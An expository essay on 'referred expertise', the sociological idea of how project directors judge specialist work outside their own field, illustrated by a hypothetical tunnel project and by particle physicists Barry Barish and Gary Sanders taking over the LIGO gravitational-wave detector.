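# Referred expertise: how managers judge specialist work they cannot do

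## The problem, and the kinds of expertise involved

Referred expertise is expertise that a person gained in one field and applies in another. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science at Cardiff University, introduced the term in 2002 to describe what the managers of large scientific projects know. A standard example is a physicist who runs a telescope project after a research career that didn't involve telescopes.

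Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, described a seemingly impossible task facing directors of large scientific projects. Directors must make technical decisions about sciences to which they have never contributed research, and the scientists who do contribute must accept and respect those decisions. The paper draws on interviews with two such directors. Gary Sanders, its second author, knew the job first-hand. A Caltech oral history lists him as project manager of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detector, in 1998, and of the Thirty Meter Telescope by 2010.

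A director may be right but ignored by specialists who think she does not understand their work, or she may have their full cooperation and be wrong. She cannot solve this by learning every field herself. In an interview for Crease (2007), in *Experts*, Collins said that nobody in a big collaboration can have all the technical skills the work requires. Collins and Sanders answered that directors get by on a combination of interactional expertise and referred expertise, and thought the same might be true of management in general. Both terms come from a larger classification and make sense only alongside its other parts.

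### Doing a thing and talking about it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice or immersion and cannot fully write down. The usual example is riding a bicycle, since most riders can't explain how they stay upright. Science involves a good deal of tacit knowledge too. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) traces Collins's interest to 1970, when he wrote a master's thesis about a research group that was trying to copy a new type of laser. He focused on the knowledge that scientists pass to one another without spelling it out, and he came to see learning a science as more like learning a language or a culture than following formulas.

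Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. A joiner who can hang a door has it in joinery. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, used a study by the sociologist Brian Wynne to argue that it doesn't require formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in the north of England. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, which mattered for managing the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to learn it from them. Collins and Evans count these farmers as experts despite their lack of degrees.

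Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work. People gain it through long conversation with the field's practitioners. A sports coach who never played the sport can have it. Collins noticed it in himself over lunch with gravitational-wave physicists, when he found he was keeping up with their conversation although he had not studied physics past school. The first published definition, in 2002, required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis".

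The later version is much bolder. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) separated a group's practices from its language, although the two usually come together, and claimed that an individual can come to understand the practices through the language alone. Someone could learn to say everything that can be said about riding a bicycle without ever having ridden one. She still could not ride, but they argued that her understanding can be as good as a rider's for making technical judgments. Directors of scientific projects depend on this claim because their job is to make such judgments.

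The evidence for interactional expertise comes largely from a version of the Turing test. A practitioner questions several people, one of whom has only the language of the field, and tries to pick that person out. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade among such physicists, but the experimenters had banned mathematical questions and edited the dialogues to remove obvious marks of style. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, questions whether the mathematics can be left out so easily, and reports that an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, when asked, called it central to his work. The test therefore supports a claim about qualitative understanding, but it is weaker evidence that a director who has only the language could judge a calculation.

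Fluency of this kind is also hard to get and perhaps hard to keep. Collins tried to acquire it in the physics of amorphous semiconductors and failed completely. Collins and Evans suspect, though they say the idea needs testing, that a person's command of the language would decay or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. The "periodic table" of expertise in their 2007 book, *Rethinking Expertise*, puts knowledge from books and journals well below interactional expertise. The lowest kind is knowing the sort of fact printed on a beer mat, which is like knowing how the bishop moves without being able to play chess. Even someone who has read the research papers may not know which of them the field takes seriously.

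Meta-expertise is expertise in judging experts and their claims. A householder uses it when she chooses between two plumbers by how they answer her questions. Some forms are purely social, where people settle a technical question they couldn't settle directly by deciding whom to trust. Other forms involve some understanding of the work itself. An architect who has never laid a tile can still tell whether a tiler has done the job well because she has seen many tiled walls.

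### Expertise at one remove

None of these kinds quite fits the director of a scientific project. Collins and Evans argued in 2002 that directors have, at best, interactional expertise in the sciences they manage, and can contribute skill in management. But if directors had nothing more, they would know no more science than a sociologist who had spent years talking to the same researchers, which Collins and Evans regarded as absurd. They proposed that directors also have experience of contributory expertise in a related science. Someone who has done original research in one field knows what it involves, and can indirectly understand what specialists in another field are doing. Collins and Evans named this "referred expertise" after the medical term "referred pain", such as pain in the leg caused by a back injury.

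They also expected managers with this background to manage much better than those without it, and with more authority and legitimacy. They thought this expectation was reasonable but did not test it.

The word "related" was a weak point in the idea from the start. Some of the LIGO scientists complained that their managers came from too distant a field, high-energy physics, which had given them a misleading picture of the skills that the detector required. Collins and Evans reported the complaint in a note. They also wrote that scientists speaking about fields remote from their own nearly always rely on myths about how science works. Referred expertise therefore lost most of its value when it came from a remote field, but the paper gave no way of measuring how far was too far. The same note mentions General Leslie Groves, an army officer who seemed to contradict the theory because he managed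 the Manhattan Project, a vast scientific enterprise, without a scientist's background.

The 2007 book placed referred expertise among the meta-expertises, next to the skills of choosing a plumber or judging a tiler. A reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), define it as "the indirect application of domain-specific contributory expertise from one domain within another". The reviewer in Physics World complained that the book left the concept undeveloped, although one of its most controversial conclusions, that scientists have little authority outside their narrow specialties, depended on it. That conclusion holds only if the general lessons of doing science are worth nothing in other fields, and the reviewer thought they were worth a lot. To referee a technical paper on gravitational waves, he would have preferred a physicist from another field to a sociologist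 who could pass the Turing test, because the physicist would bring basic physics, mathematics, and practice with instruments and data.

His list is hard to fit into the 2007 classification. Mathematics and the handling of instruments are technical knowledge, so they do not fit well in a category for skills in judging experts.

### The split of 2016

*Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) divides referred expertise into two kinds. It classes technical referred expertise as a specialist expertise and keeps referred discrimination among the meta-expertises. In this report, the source field is the one where the manager learned, and the target field is the one she now has to judge.

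Technical referred expertise is technical knowledge from one field that a manager brings to another, for example from high-energy physics to gravitational-wave physics. It works only if the manager also has interactional expertise in the target field. A fact learned in the source field depends on conditions, most of which go unstated because everyone there takes them for granted. To use the fact elsewhere, the manager must know which of those conditions still hold, what the fact corresponds to in the target field, and whether the specialists there already allow for it. The specialists convey this in how they talk about their work. A manager who cannot follow that talk will apply the fact anyway and will be unable to notice when it does not fit.

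*Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) later applied the idea to astrophysicists who moved into gravitational-wave physics before the first detection, when the two communities were still distinct. They brought expertise from their old field and fitted in by learning the language of the new one.

Referred discrimination is skill in judging specialists as people. Collins and colleagues had in mind managers who develop this skill by dealing with scientists in one field and then use it in another. Their example is overselling. Scientists who champion an approach often insist that rival ideas cannot work and that their own is simple and ready to use. An experienced manager has heard such claims before and knows when to discount them, by how much, and when to take them at face value. She does not need to be fluent in the target field's language, because she is recognizing behavior she has seen in other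 scientists.

A manager who relies on referred expertise assumes that specialists in the target field behave like those in the source field. If people in one field habitually overstate their claims and people in the other habitually hedge, her usual discount will mislead her, and she may not find out why. The definition also implies, though Collins and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, that a person can acquire referred discrimination by managing scientists, without having done research. This may partly explain someone like Groves.

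Referred discrimination is easily confused with domain-specific discrimination, Collins and colleagues' term for a skill that scientists themselves have. Gravitational-wave physicists, like any specialists, weigh a result partly by who produced it. They consider whether they have worked with the person and found him honest, whether his earlier experiments failed, and how he presents his data. Both skills involve judging people, but domain-specific discrimination depends on knowing the particular people and the field's gossip, so it comes only with membership of the community, which also brings interactional expertise. An incoming manager can tell when a scientist is promoting his result but will not yet know whether he is usually right.

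Even after the split, Collins and Evans wrote in *Expertise Revisited I* that it was unclear whether managers of technical projects are a special kind of interactional expert or contributory experts who use referred expertise, and that the choice did not seem to matter much. It may not matter for the classification, but it matters a great deal to anyone appointing a director, because only the second reading requires a candidate to have had a research career in some field.

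### What a project can buy in

Much outside expertise enters a scientific project as what Collins and colleagues call a "deliverable", a technical service that the project's specialists obtain from someone in another field, such as a literature review, the solution to a set of equations or the analysis of a data set. The supplier can follow a fixed formula and need not know what the result is for. The specialists who asked for it fit it into their own work and take responsibility for the fit. If that requires some understanding of the supplier's field, the specialists must have it themselves.

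This follows from a rule that Collins and Evans set out in 2002. When two kinds of expertise have to combine, only one side needs to speak the other's language, and only that side can take responsibility for the combination. With a deliverable, that side is the target specialists. With technical referred expertise, it is the manager, who has the outside knowledge and makes the decision that depends on it. She cannot leave the specialists to combine the two kinds of expertise, because they have to accept her decision.

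Collins and colleagues place ordinary project management between deliverables and what they call support, but closer to deliverables. It includes Gantt charts (bar charts that show which task runs when), accounts and spending decisions. Their extreme example of support is the truck driver who brings the laboratory its heating fuel. The laboratory could not run without him, but he does not need to know its physics. Skill with schedules and accounts works in much the same way in any field, so a project can hire people who have it, but for the same reason it does not help a director decide whether a specialist's claim is true.

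### A bridge engineer in charge of a tunnel

Suppose a company puts an engineer who has built bridges for twenty years in charge of a tunnel that will pass through a layer of mudstone. The project's geologist reports that the layer is safe to dig through, and the engineer has to decide whether to go ahead.

The geologist has contributory expertise in geology. He has described hundreds of drill cores, the cylinders of rock taken from a borehole, and can tell a good deal from how one breaks in his hands. This skill is tacit knowledge, and little of it will be in his report.

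On her first day the engineer can do ordinary management. She can see that the report came two weeks late and compare the cost of ten more boreholes with that of a month of idle crew. Neither skill helps her judge whether the rock is safe. The geologist has sent his borehole readings to a statistician, who fits a curve to them and sends it back. The curve is a deliverable. The statistician need not know that anyone is digging a tunnel, and the geologist must say what the curve means for the mudstone.

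She can also use referred discrimination right away. The geologist, who proposed this route, calls the digging straightforward and says the rival route would never have worked. Over twenty years she has heard steel and concrete specialists talk about their own favorite designs in the same tone, so she gives his confidence less weight and asks a geologist who preferred the other route to look at the same cores. This is sensible, but she has learned nothing about mudstone. If she had worked among geologists for longer, she might have known that this man always talks like that and is seldom wrong about soft rock, which would be domain-specific discrimination.

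Her technical knowledge is more dangerous. A bridge pier presses down on the rock beneath it, so an engineer mainly needs to know whether the rock is strong enough to bear the load. She sees in the report that the rock is more than strong enough for any pier, and agrees that the layer is safe. But digging a tunnel removes rock that was holding the neighboring rock in place, and blocks separated by open cracks can fall into the tunnel however strong each one is. She has the beginnings of technical referred expertise but no interactional expertise, and this has led her to agree with the geologist for a bad reason.

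After a year of site visits and arguments with the tunnel crew, she can make better use of the same knowledge. She has heard tunnelers ask how long a roof will stand unsupported and which way the cracks run relative to the tunnel. She still could not describe a core herself, but she remembers from bridge foundations that small samples tend to test stronger than the rock they came from, because samples with cracks often fall apart before testing. She also remembers that water in the cracks makes it easier for blocks to slide. So she asks the geologist whether he measured the water pressure in the layer after the winter rains or only in August, and he has to go and check. The question came from her knowledge of bridges, and she could ask it usefully because she had learned how tunnelers think about a roof.

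Suppose next that the foreman of the tunneling machine tells her that wet mudstone will clog the cutting head, whatever the geologist thinks of the roof. She now has two target fields, and their specialists disagree about what the important question is. A reviewer for American Scientist argued that the classification makes sense when a single specialty is plainly the relevant one, but less sense when several specialties and their go-betweens compete. The engineer would need the language of both fields to question both men, and the classification has no rule for choosing between them if they both give good answers.

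## Particle physicists take over the LIGO gravitational-wave detector

Gary Sanders, who wrote the 2007 paper on directors with Collins, had faced the problem himself at LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and MIT ran the project with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Barry Barish, a particle physicist at Caltech, became director in 1994 and hired Sanders, also a particle physicist, as project manager. Neither had worked on detecting gravitational waves. Within a few years they had changed the laser and much of the electronics, and at least half of the original team had left.

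### How LIGO works

Gravitational waves are traveling disturbances in spacetime. Einstein's theory of relativity predicts that they come from accelerating masses, such as two black holes that circle each other and collide. A passing wave changes distances by a minute amount, and LIGO looks for this change by comparing the lengths of two arms. According to a review essay in Inference, a laser shines on a partly reflecting mirror, which splits the light into two beams. Each beam travels down one of the arms, which are four kilometers long and at right angles to each other, and reflects off a mirror at the far end. If the length of one arm changes relative to the other, the returning light waves line up differently, and the pattern they make together shifts.

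A gravitational wave can only shift a mirror that is free to move. Physicists bolt mirrors down on a laboratory bench, but LIGO's mirrors hang from wires like pendulums, so ground tremors and tides move them too. Sensors detect when a mirror starts to tilt or drift, and small magnets push it back. These corrections work at different frequencies from the waves LIGO looks for, so in principle they don't hide a wave.

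Caltech worked on these techniques with a prototype whose arms were 40 meters long. Ronald Drever, a Scottish physicist whom Caltech recruited from Glasgow in the late 1970s, designed the prototype. The AEI, a German institute for gravitational physics, credits him in *Ronald Drever, founding father of LIGO, passed away at age 85* (2017) with several major parts of LIGO's layout, including the use of Fabry-Perot cavities. In these cavities, light bounces many times between two mirrors in each arm, so a small change in length has a larger effect.

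Drever (1997) traced his liking for rough experiments, done quickly with whatever was at hand, to a professor at Glasgow who had been a student of Ernest Rutherford, the pioneer of nuclear physics. As a young researcher, Drever had tested a theory about inertia in his parents' back garden, using car batteries and equipment borrowed from a student laboratory. He thought his result was probably better than that of an American competitor with much more sophisticated apparatus.

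### The project that Barish inherited

Until 1987 Drever ran the project jointly with Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, and Rainer Weiss of MIT. In an account for the Shaw Prize, Weiss recalled that a committee of outside scientists urged NSF in 1986 to put one director in charge. The job went to Rochus Vogt, who also came from another field. Caltech's *Rochus E. (Robbie) Vogt* lists cosmic radiation and gamma-ray astronomy among his research interests, and he had just spent four years as the university's provost.

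Vogt therefore had to settle arguments between specialists, just as Barish later did. Drever and Weiss disagreed about how to send light back and forth in the arms. Vogt annoyed Weiss by choosing Drever's cavities over Weiss's method, and LIGO kept them. But Vogt also fell out with Drever, who lost his place on the project in July 1992, two years before the particle physicists arrived. A faculty committee reported in Drever's favor that October. In 1994 Caltech let him choose between rejoining LIGO as an ordinary member and starting a new laboratory with $1 million, and he chose the laboratory.

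By then the project had failed a technical review in the summer of 1992 and a management review in the spring of 1993. Barish (1998), in an interview for the Caltech archive, called them the harshest he had seen. NSF had not released any construction money. Sanders (1998), also interviewed for the archive, said NSF had told Congress not to give Caltech the $35 million due that year, which usually kills a project.

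Stanley Whitcomb, Vogt's deputy, who stayed for decades, gave a different explanation for one of these failures. Whitcomb (2017) recalled that NSF gave the reviewers a list of questions that covered costs and schedules, but left those topics out of the version it sent the team. The team prepared for a scientific review and had no cost estimates to show. When it complained, a reviewer replied that a real project always has such figures ready. Whitcomb saw some merit in this, but he said NSF had no such standard yet and was still adapting methods from the Department of Energy, which paid for particle physics. If this was the 1993 review, as it seems to have been, one of its two leaders came from that department and the other was a former deputy director of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory. So particle physicists' ideas about running a project had already counted against the old team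 before Barish took over.

After the failed review, NSF called Vogt to Washington, and he lost the directorship early in 1994. A few months earlier, Congress had cancelled the Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, which ended Barish and Sanders's work on a $500 million detector for it. When Caltech offered Barish the job, he asked for a month to study the project.

He learned very little in that month. When he asked about current costs, the team gave him its 1989 proposal. Most of the other information was in private filing cabinets. Vogt talked to him for hours but, Barish said, told him little. He visited MIT, but he lacked an insider's domain-specific discrimination. He did not know the people there, and it was easier to learn from colleagues he knew "how to read".

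He could quickly estimate the cost of the buildings and the vacuum system, since particle physics has plenty of both, but he could not tell whether the rest of the design would work. At the start of the month he had planned to accept the job only if he could see that LIGO was feasible. He accepted instead because he could not prove to himself that it was impossible. Referred expertise had not let him judge the project from outside, and he made the technical judgments he is known for after he took the job.

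Sanders was in a better position to judge whether NSF wanted LIGO to go ahead. The agency's program officer for the project was an old acquaintance who had run the experimental program at Brookhaven, another particle physics laboratory, in 1971. When he told Sanders that NSF really did want it, Sanders felt he could believe him.

### From green light to infrared

The 1989 design and the 40-meter prototype both used argon-ion lasers, gas lasers that produced green light. In *Success in scientific management*, a 2020 CERN Courier interview, Barish explained that the interferometer specialists were comfortable with this laser because they were used to small optics on laboratory benches, where they could see the beam and line up the mirrors by eye. The most promising new lasers were solid-state lasers, which make light in a solid material, and the ones suited to LIGO emitted invisible infrared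 light.

Barish did not mind that the beam was invisible, because particle physicists never see their beams. They steer them with magnets and detect them with instruments. He thought the objection was a matter of habit.

This removed an objection to the new laser, but his reasons for adopting one were more general. In 1998 he compared gas lasers to the vacuum tubes in old radios and solid-state lasers to transistors. Gas lasers drifted too much and could not supply the power that later versions of LIGO would need, while solid-state lasers were improving fast and companies could manufacture them. He also looked at other detector projects, and said the Japanese, German-Scottish and French-Italian ones all used solid-state lasers.

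LIGO had to choose its laser before it bought its mirrors. A manufacturer coats a mirror to reflect light of one frequency, so a mirror made for green light is useless for infrared. If LIGO bought its optics for the argon laser and changed the laser later, it would have to replace all of them, at great expense.

Even so, Barish waited a while before he forced the change, because the team had worked on LIGO for years and was suspicious of newcomers. He then asked three of the most advanced groups working on this type of laser, in Hannover in Germany, in Adelaide in Australia, and at Stanford in California, to work with LIGO. They became the core of its laser group.

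This decision involved several kinds of judgment. Familiarity with invisible beams counts as technical referred expertise, though only a very small amount. Barish could not have learned from particle physics whether a solid-state laser would be steady enough to detect a gravitational wave, so he needed laser specialists for that. Giving weight to the choices of rival projects was a judgment about whom to trust. Recruiting the three groups and timing the announcement were general management. Barish also needed to know how mirror coatings limit the choice of laser, which is common knowledge among people who work with lasers. He either already knew this or picked it up quickly.

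How much credit particle physics deserves is uncertain, because specialists in other countries had already reached the same conclusion, and a well-informed director from almost any part of physics might have done so too. In 1998 Barish said LIGO's own team had not reached it mainly because the team was isolated. He said that Vogt had put a "shield" around the project, that no information went in or out, and that nobody inside debated the design. In 2020 he pointed to the team's habits with visible light. If isolation was the main cause, the team needed someone who would look at other projects and had the authority to act on what he saw. The 2020 explanation makes the director's background in particle physics more important, but Barish offered it a quarter of a century after the event. Both explanations are his, and neither interview includes an argument for the argon laser by someone who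 wanted to keep it.

### Twenty knobs

Barish considered the control system the hardest technical problem in LIGO, apart from the precision the whole instrument required. The sensors and magnets had to correct fifteen or twenty different movements of the mirrors, and correcting one movement could cause another. For example, straightening a tilted mirror also changed its distance from another mirror, so that distance had to be corrected too.

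He recognized the problem from his doctoral research around 1960 on Berkeley's 184-inch cyclotron, an early type of particle accelerator. Its operators tuned the beam by turning knobs on a control panel, and there was always one operator who could make the machine run well. This operator knew, for instance, that turning knob 8 also affected knob 1, and he adjusted both. He couldn't quite write this down, so the others didn't do it. His skill was tacit knowledge, as described in the previous section.

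LIGO's designers could not rely on an operator like that. Two knobs that disturb each other give the operator two side effects to remember, but twenty knobs have 380 possible side effects, because each can disturb the other nineteen. Moving one mirror without disturbing anything else requires a combination of corrections whose side effects cancel. Finding it amounts to solving twenty equations at once, and the process must be repeated a moment later. Barish added that physicists could calculate only some of the couplings in advance, and that the corrections must not introduce noise, which could drown out a gravitational wave.

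An engineer who had built radar controls at Hughes Aircraft, an American defense contractor, had designed much of the analog electronics on the 40-meter prototype. Barish thought he was good at his trade but out of date. An analog circuit's response is built into its wiring, so its designer has to decide in advance how the instrument's movements affect one another, and in LIGO this was too uncertain. With digital control, a computer calculates the corrections, and the physicists can change the program as they learn how the instrument behaves. Barish believed that analog control was the main reason the prototype was so hard to run reliably. A slight change in temperature altered the settings of more knobs than anyone could handle.

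He moved as much of the system as he could to digital control, but some parts still needed analog circuits, and the project had not designed the whole system for computers from the start. In 1998 he called the result a patchwork that did not entirely make sense and said he wasn't proud of it. He blamed the delay, saying LIGO would have had an integrated design if the team had begun the change soon after 1989.

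This is a much better example of technical referred expertise than the laser. Barish had seen coupled controls on the cyclotron and recognized them in LIGO, which had nothing else in common with it. A talented operator could overcome the coupling on the cyclotron, but Barish also saw that LIGO had too many knobs for that to work. Whitcomb, who led the detector group from about 1996, confirmed that the requirements for different parts of LIGO were more interconnected than in most large science projects, and said that his group was always loosening one requirement to make up for trouble with another.

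The theory also requires a manager in Barish's position to have interactional expertise in the target field. Barish could explain LIGO's mirrors and circuits fluently in the interview, but by then he had been director for four years. It is unclear from the interview whether the cyclotron first led him to doubt the control system or gave him a good way to explain a doubt he had picked up from LIGO's engineers.

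### Talk of magic

Some veterans told Barish that only people who had been with LIGO for years could make the instrument work. He called this a myth and warned, "You have to be careful when people start talking about magic being involved." He said a machine is "fundamentally unsound" if nobody can learn to run it without seven years on the project.

He could apply this rule without knowing anything about interferometers, because he was listening to how specialists talked about their own importance. This makes it a case of referred discrimination. He said the specialists protected their jobs by keeping what they knew in their heads and filing cabinets, and he thought this explained why they talked that way.

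His own cyclotron story shows a weakness in the rule, because the operator at Berkeley really did have a special skill, and the machine ran well when he used it. Collins's first study in this area, of scientists trying to copy a laser, was about this kind of know-how. The claim that a skill takes years to learn may be a way of protecting a job, a sign of bad design, or simply true, and a manager can't tell which from talk alone. At LIGO, Barish also had an unreliable prototype and too many knobs for any operator, and these were better reasons for changing the controls than anything the veterans said.

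He also needed the old team's know-how himself. Little of it was written down, so he tried to keep them until the project had got the technical information out of them. When LIGO began installing its detectors in 1998, Whitcomb realized that almost nobody at the two sites, in Washington State and Louisiana, had worked on the laboratory prototype. Newcomers could eventually learn the "magic", but someone experienced had to be there. Whitcomb agreed with his wife that he would spend about half his time at the Washington site for six to nine months. He ended up spending two weeks in every three there for four years.

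### The people who left

Sanders said that about twenty of the original thirty or forty people left. He described them as people who had suffered through the fight over Vogt and Drever, and compared the team he met in 1994 to the residents of a shelter for battered women. Whitcomb found this moderately perceptive but also blamed the rest of Caltech, where many professors resented the positions and laboratory space LIGO took up. Vogt once told the team that a senior professor had called them third-class scientists.

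Accounts differ on how people came to leave. Sanders said in 1998 that nobody had asked them to, and that they had roles, watched the project grow around them, and left. Barish said the same year that he had not fired them, but in 2020 he said that his first difficult problem had been to make LIGO smaller "by moving people out" who would not be able to contribute in the longer term. Whitcomb's recollection was closer to Barish's later account. He believed that Sanders deliberately pushed out Robert Spero, who had been on the Caltech project since its early days, by giving him tasks at which he would fail until he realized he should leave. In 1998, Barish told the archive that Spero had not been constructive and could not adapt, while Sanders counted him among the "bright scientists" the project had lost.

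Whitcomb stayed, but he had reasons to feel displaced. Barish told him early on that someone else would be the deputy, asked him to give fewer talks, and did not consult him on the buildings. Nobody invited him to the groundbreaking in Washington State, although he had done the environmental report for the site. Barish, Sanders and the financial manager met every Monday without him for what Sanders's calendar called a leadership lunch. Whitcomb thought that the new directors clearly preferred new ideas to old ones, and that at first they did not appreciate how much the team had achieved or how hard it had been. His view of the team's achievements conflicts with Barish's claim that LIGO stood still from 1989 to 1994.

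Barish also tried to find a role for Vogt, who agreed after weeks of long conversations to lead the group that would design the detector. Whitcomb said Vogt did some good work, particularly on the design requirements, but found it hard to take orders on a project he used to run. Vogt resigned after a year and a half or two years. According to Whitcomb, Vogt expected the resignation to force Barish to back down, and expected Whitcomb to resign too. Whitcomb, who did not have tenure to fall back on, instead accepted Barish's offer to lead the group, and he and Vogt stopped speaking.

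Sanders attributed the departures to a difference in how scientists in the two fields work. In particle physics, he said, a scientist spends a few years building an instrument and then a few years doing science with it. He had worked this way since high school, when he helped to build a cyclotron. He told the LIGO scientists that construction was like a sandstorm, which would pass if they endured it, and that great science would follow. He thought this probably did not persuade them. His new colleagues worked on a university campus, where scientists earn their reputations by following up ideas and publishing them, and a few years of writing specifications could end a career. Specialists in the target field did not behave like those in his source field. He also admitted that he never quite understood how to run the project successfully and still make these people feel productive.

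Barish came from the same field as the other director and saw the same departures, but he drew the opposite lesson. He said his biggest mistake at LIGO was letting people who could no longer work constructively stay too long, and that he now understood why corporate managers get rid of a whole team at once.

Drever had no part in these departures. In *Gravity's Shadow*, his review of Collins's book of the same name, Drever (2005) wrote that a detector kilometers long would cost far more and could turn the work of a small research group into something like the construction of an accelerator. He wrote that this happened "in a particularly dramatic way" at Caltech, with unfortunate effects for everyone involved. He thought Collins had summarized the trouble carefully and had left out many details. He thought it mattered more that LIGO had become a worldwide effort with hundreds of collaborators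 and a reasonable chance of seeing gravitational waves.

In *Growing Pains*, his article on how LIGO became big science, Collins grants that the people involved mattered, but he relates the project's "sometimes traumatic" reorganizations mainly to changes in the science and to the politics around it. He leaves open whether LIGO's science was ready for the routine that the project now followed. Barish had a similar worry. In an ordinary experiment, he said, the team freezes the design and then builds it, but nobody yet knew how to build an instrument sensitive enough to detect gravitational waves, so LIGO had to keep changing. In 2020 he described his solution as a hybrid between the strict hierarchy of a bridge-building project and the loose style of a physics department. Most of this is general management, but he learned it on particle physics projects that kept growing, and he doubted that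 a textbook would have taught it.

### Winners' recollections

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from people who won. Whitcomb is the best check on them, but he stayed and rose to chief scientist, so he was partly a winner too. He avoided the subject in his 1997 interview and explained twenty years later that this was partly because he was afraid of losing his job. In the foreword to the later interview, he warned readers that memories can be "elastic" and that they should not accept his version without question.

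Collins (1999) mentioned in *Contribution to LIGO Newsletter, February, 1999* that Sanders, then LIGO's deputy director, had invited him to write the piece. Eight years later the two published their joint paper on how directors decide. LIGO was therefore an example of referred expertise and also the project that Sanders, who co-wrote the paper, had helped direct. This doesn't make the account wrong, but LIGO cannot serve as an independent test of the theory.

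The 1998 interviews are more useful than one might expect. Collins and Evans did not publish the term "referred expertise" until 2002, so Barish was not fitting his cyclotron story to their theory. He also spoke before anyone knew whether LIGO would work. And he said things that people seldom invent because they did him no credit, describing the control system as a patchwork and his own treatment of Vogt as a failure.

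His testimony is good evidence of the reasons he gave while the project was still at risk, but it is weak evidence of what the old team believed and cannot show that the team would have failed without him. Comparing what he and Sanders predicted in 1998 with what happened is a fairer test of his judgment.

### Forecasts and outcome

Sanders was the more confident. In October 1998 he said that construction was about 90 percent complete and that he saw no obstacles. He and Barish had promised NSF that by the end of 2001 all three of LIGO's interferometers would be running at design sensitivity, the smallest change in length the first version was meant to detect. When they first reviewed the project in 1994, they had agreed that it was "easier" than their work at the Super Collider. Sanders still thought so in almost every respect, including management, money, schedule and technology. But he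 acknowledged that LIGO was trying to go beyond some physical limits that the Super Collider would not have approached, and that controlling the instrument and finding its sources of noise might be hard to predict.

Barish had sounded much less sure that summer. His public date was 2002, two and a half years after construction ended. He admitted choosing this interval "out of nothing but a sense of what I could get away with", and he doubted it was long enough. He expected about three years of suffering and said he was still scared.

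One of his reasons shows how referred expertise can go wrong. Physicists had turned on equally complicated accelerators very quickly, so a particle physicist might have expected the same of LIGO. Barish said the comparison did not hold because those machines had well-integrated designs and LIGO did not. Sanders also knew that control was a risk, but he mostly measured progress by finished tasks, which is a poor guide to how long it takes to find the noise in an instrument nobody has run before.

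Barish's doubts turned out to be more justified than Sanders's confidence. Whitcomb was still installing and adjusting detectors in 2002. The initial detectors reached their design sensitivity only around 2005, three or four years later than the directors had said. Whitcomb dates a data run called S5 to that year. The buildings and the vacuum system, which Barish had said he never worried about, were built much as planned.

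The first detection took another decade. On September 14, 2015, more than twenty years after the project received its construction money, LIGO recorded the waves from two colliding black holes. Whitcomb saw the news at about four in the morning, a day before he was due to retire. Barish (2020), in *Interview of Barry Barish*, described years of small improvements to the detectors and one fundamental advance, active seismic isolation, which protects the mirrors from ground motion. Barish, Weiss and Thorne shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2017.

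Meeting the original promise would therefore not have been enough to detect anything. Barish had said in 1998 that the 1989 design was not good enough to detect gravitational waves, and that the idea was to build something that could evolve. The detection bears him out on this point, which was his most important judgment and the one that had the least to do with lasers or knobs. Vogt and Thorne had also said that LIGO would evolve, but Barish complained that they had done nothing to make that possible, such as opening the project to outsiders and encouraging argument about the design.

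The detection does not settle whether a particle physicist was the right person to lead LIGO. Vogt had also come from another branch of physics. Sanders thought Vogt might have succeeded in the 1950s, and his choice of Drever's cavities was sound, but the project nearly failed under him, so research experience in another field was evidently not enough. Barish's experience with large projects, his standing at Caltech and NSF's willingness to try again may each have mattered as much as anything he had learned in particle physics. According to Whitcomb, NSF's confidence returned almost as soon as Barish took over, before he could have fixed much of the technology. Whitcomb nevertheless came to regard leaders from particle physics as crucial to LIGO's success, even though they had pushed him aside.

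## Two project directors explain how they decide

Barish and Sanders described to Caltech's archive in 1998 how they ran LIGO, before anyone had a theory of the expertise they were using. Collins and Sanders offered a theory in 2007, in a paper based on interviews with two project directors. Cardiff University's public repository holds the abstract but not the full text, and the abstract does not name the directors. Sanders is very probably one of them, because the keywords include LIGO and the Thirty Meter Telescope, a planned observatory for visible and infrared light, and he managed both projects. The paper's title, about being handed the keys and told to drive, would also suit his arrival at LIGO.

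Collins's later papers with other colleagues help to show how a director uses interactional and referred expertise for different parts of her work. Collins and Evans cite the 2007 paper for the claim that interactional expertise is a principal resource of technical managers. A director needs it at every meeting, to follow the specialists' claims and ask questions they will take seriously. Referred expertise helps her judge questions the specialists can't settle for her, such as whether a problem that worries them is fatal or only tedious.

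In an appendix written with the cognitive scientist Jeff Shrager, Collins and Sanders compare referred expertise with contributory expertise. The same knowledge can be both. Barish's knowledge of the Berkeley cyclotron was contributory when he did particle physics and referred when he used it on LIGO's mirrors. In particle physics he could run the experiment and publish the result himself, while at LIGO he used his knowledge mainly to judge the work of people who did those things.

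The border is still hard to draw. Collins and colleagues noted in 2016 that peer reviewers and committee members count mainly as interactional experts, yet clearly contribute to the sciences they assess. They had no solution, and in a footnote they set managers aside as "a more complicated case".

### What the engineers asked for

Sanders's 1998 interview, *Gary H. Sanders*, gives some idea of how he won the specialists' cooperation. He recalled that LIGO's engineers asked only that, if he took the job, he make a decision whenever they brought him something that was ready for one. They felt that Vogt, the previous director, couldn't, and Sanders agreed that Vogt tortured himself over decisions. Vogt argued that nobody could deal with complex decisions while under attack, and Sanders granted him that.

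The engineers had done the technical work and needed somebody to make decisions, which Sanders had practice doing. They did not ask him to understand interferometers. But a director can please engineers by making quick decisions, even bad ones, so their goodwill is poor evidence that his decisions were right.

Scientists were harder to win over. Some who left LIGO felt the project owed them senior posts, but Sanders thought they were unsuited to those jobs. He'd had more success with physicists at the Super Collider, when he was looking for partners to build a detector. He told them the design was still open, because they were proud, smart people who would not want to be handed something fixed. At LIGO he needed people to stop designing and build. He thought Drever had probably contributed more of the detector's key techniques than anyone else, but was totally unsuited to a large project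 because he could not stop perfecting a design.

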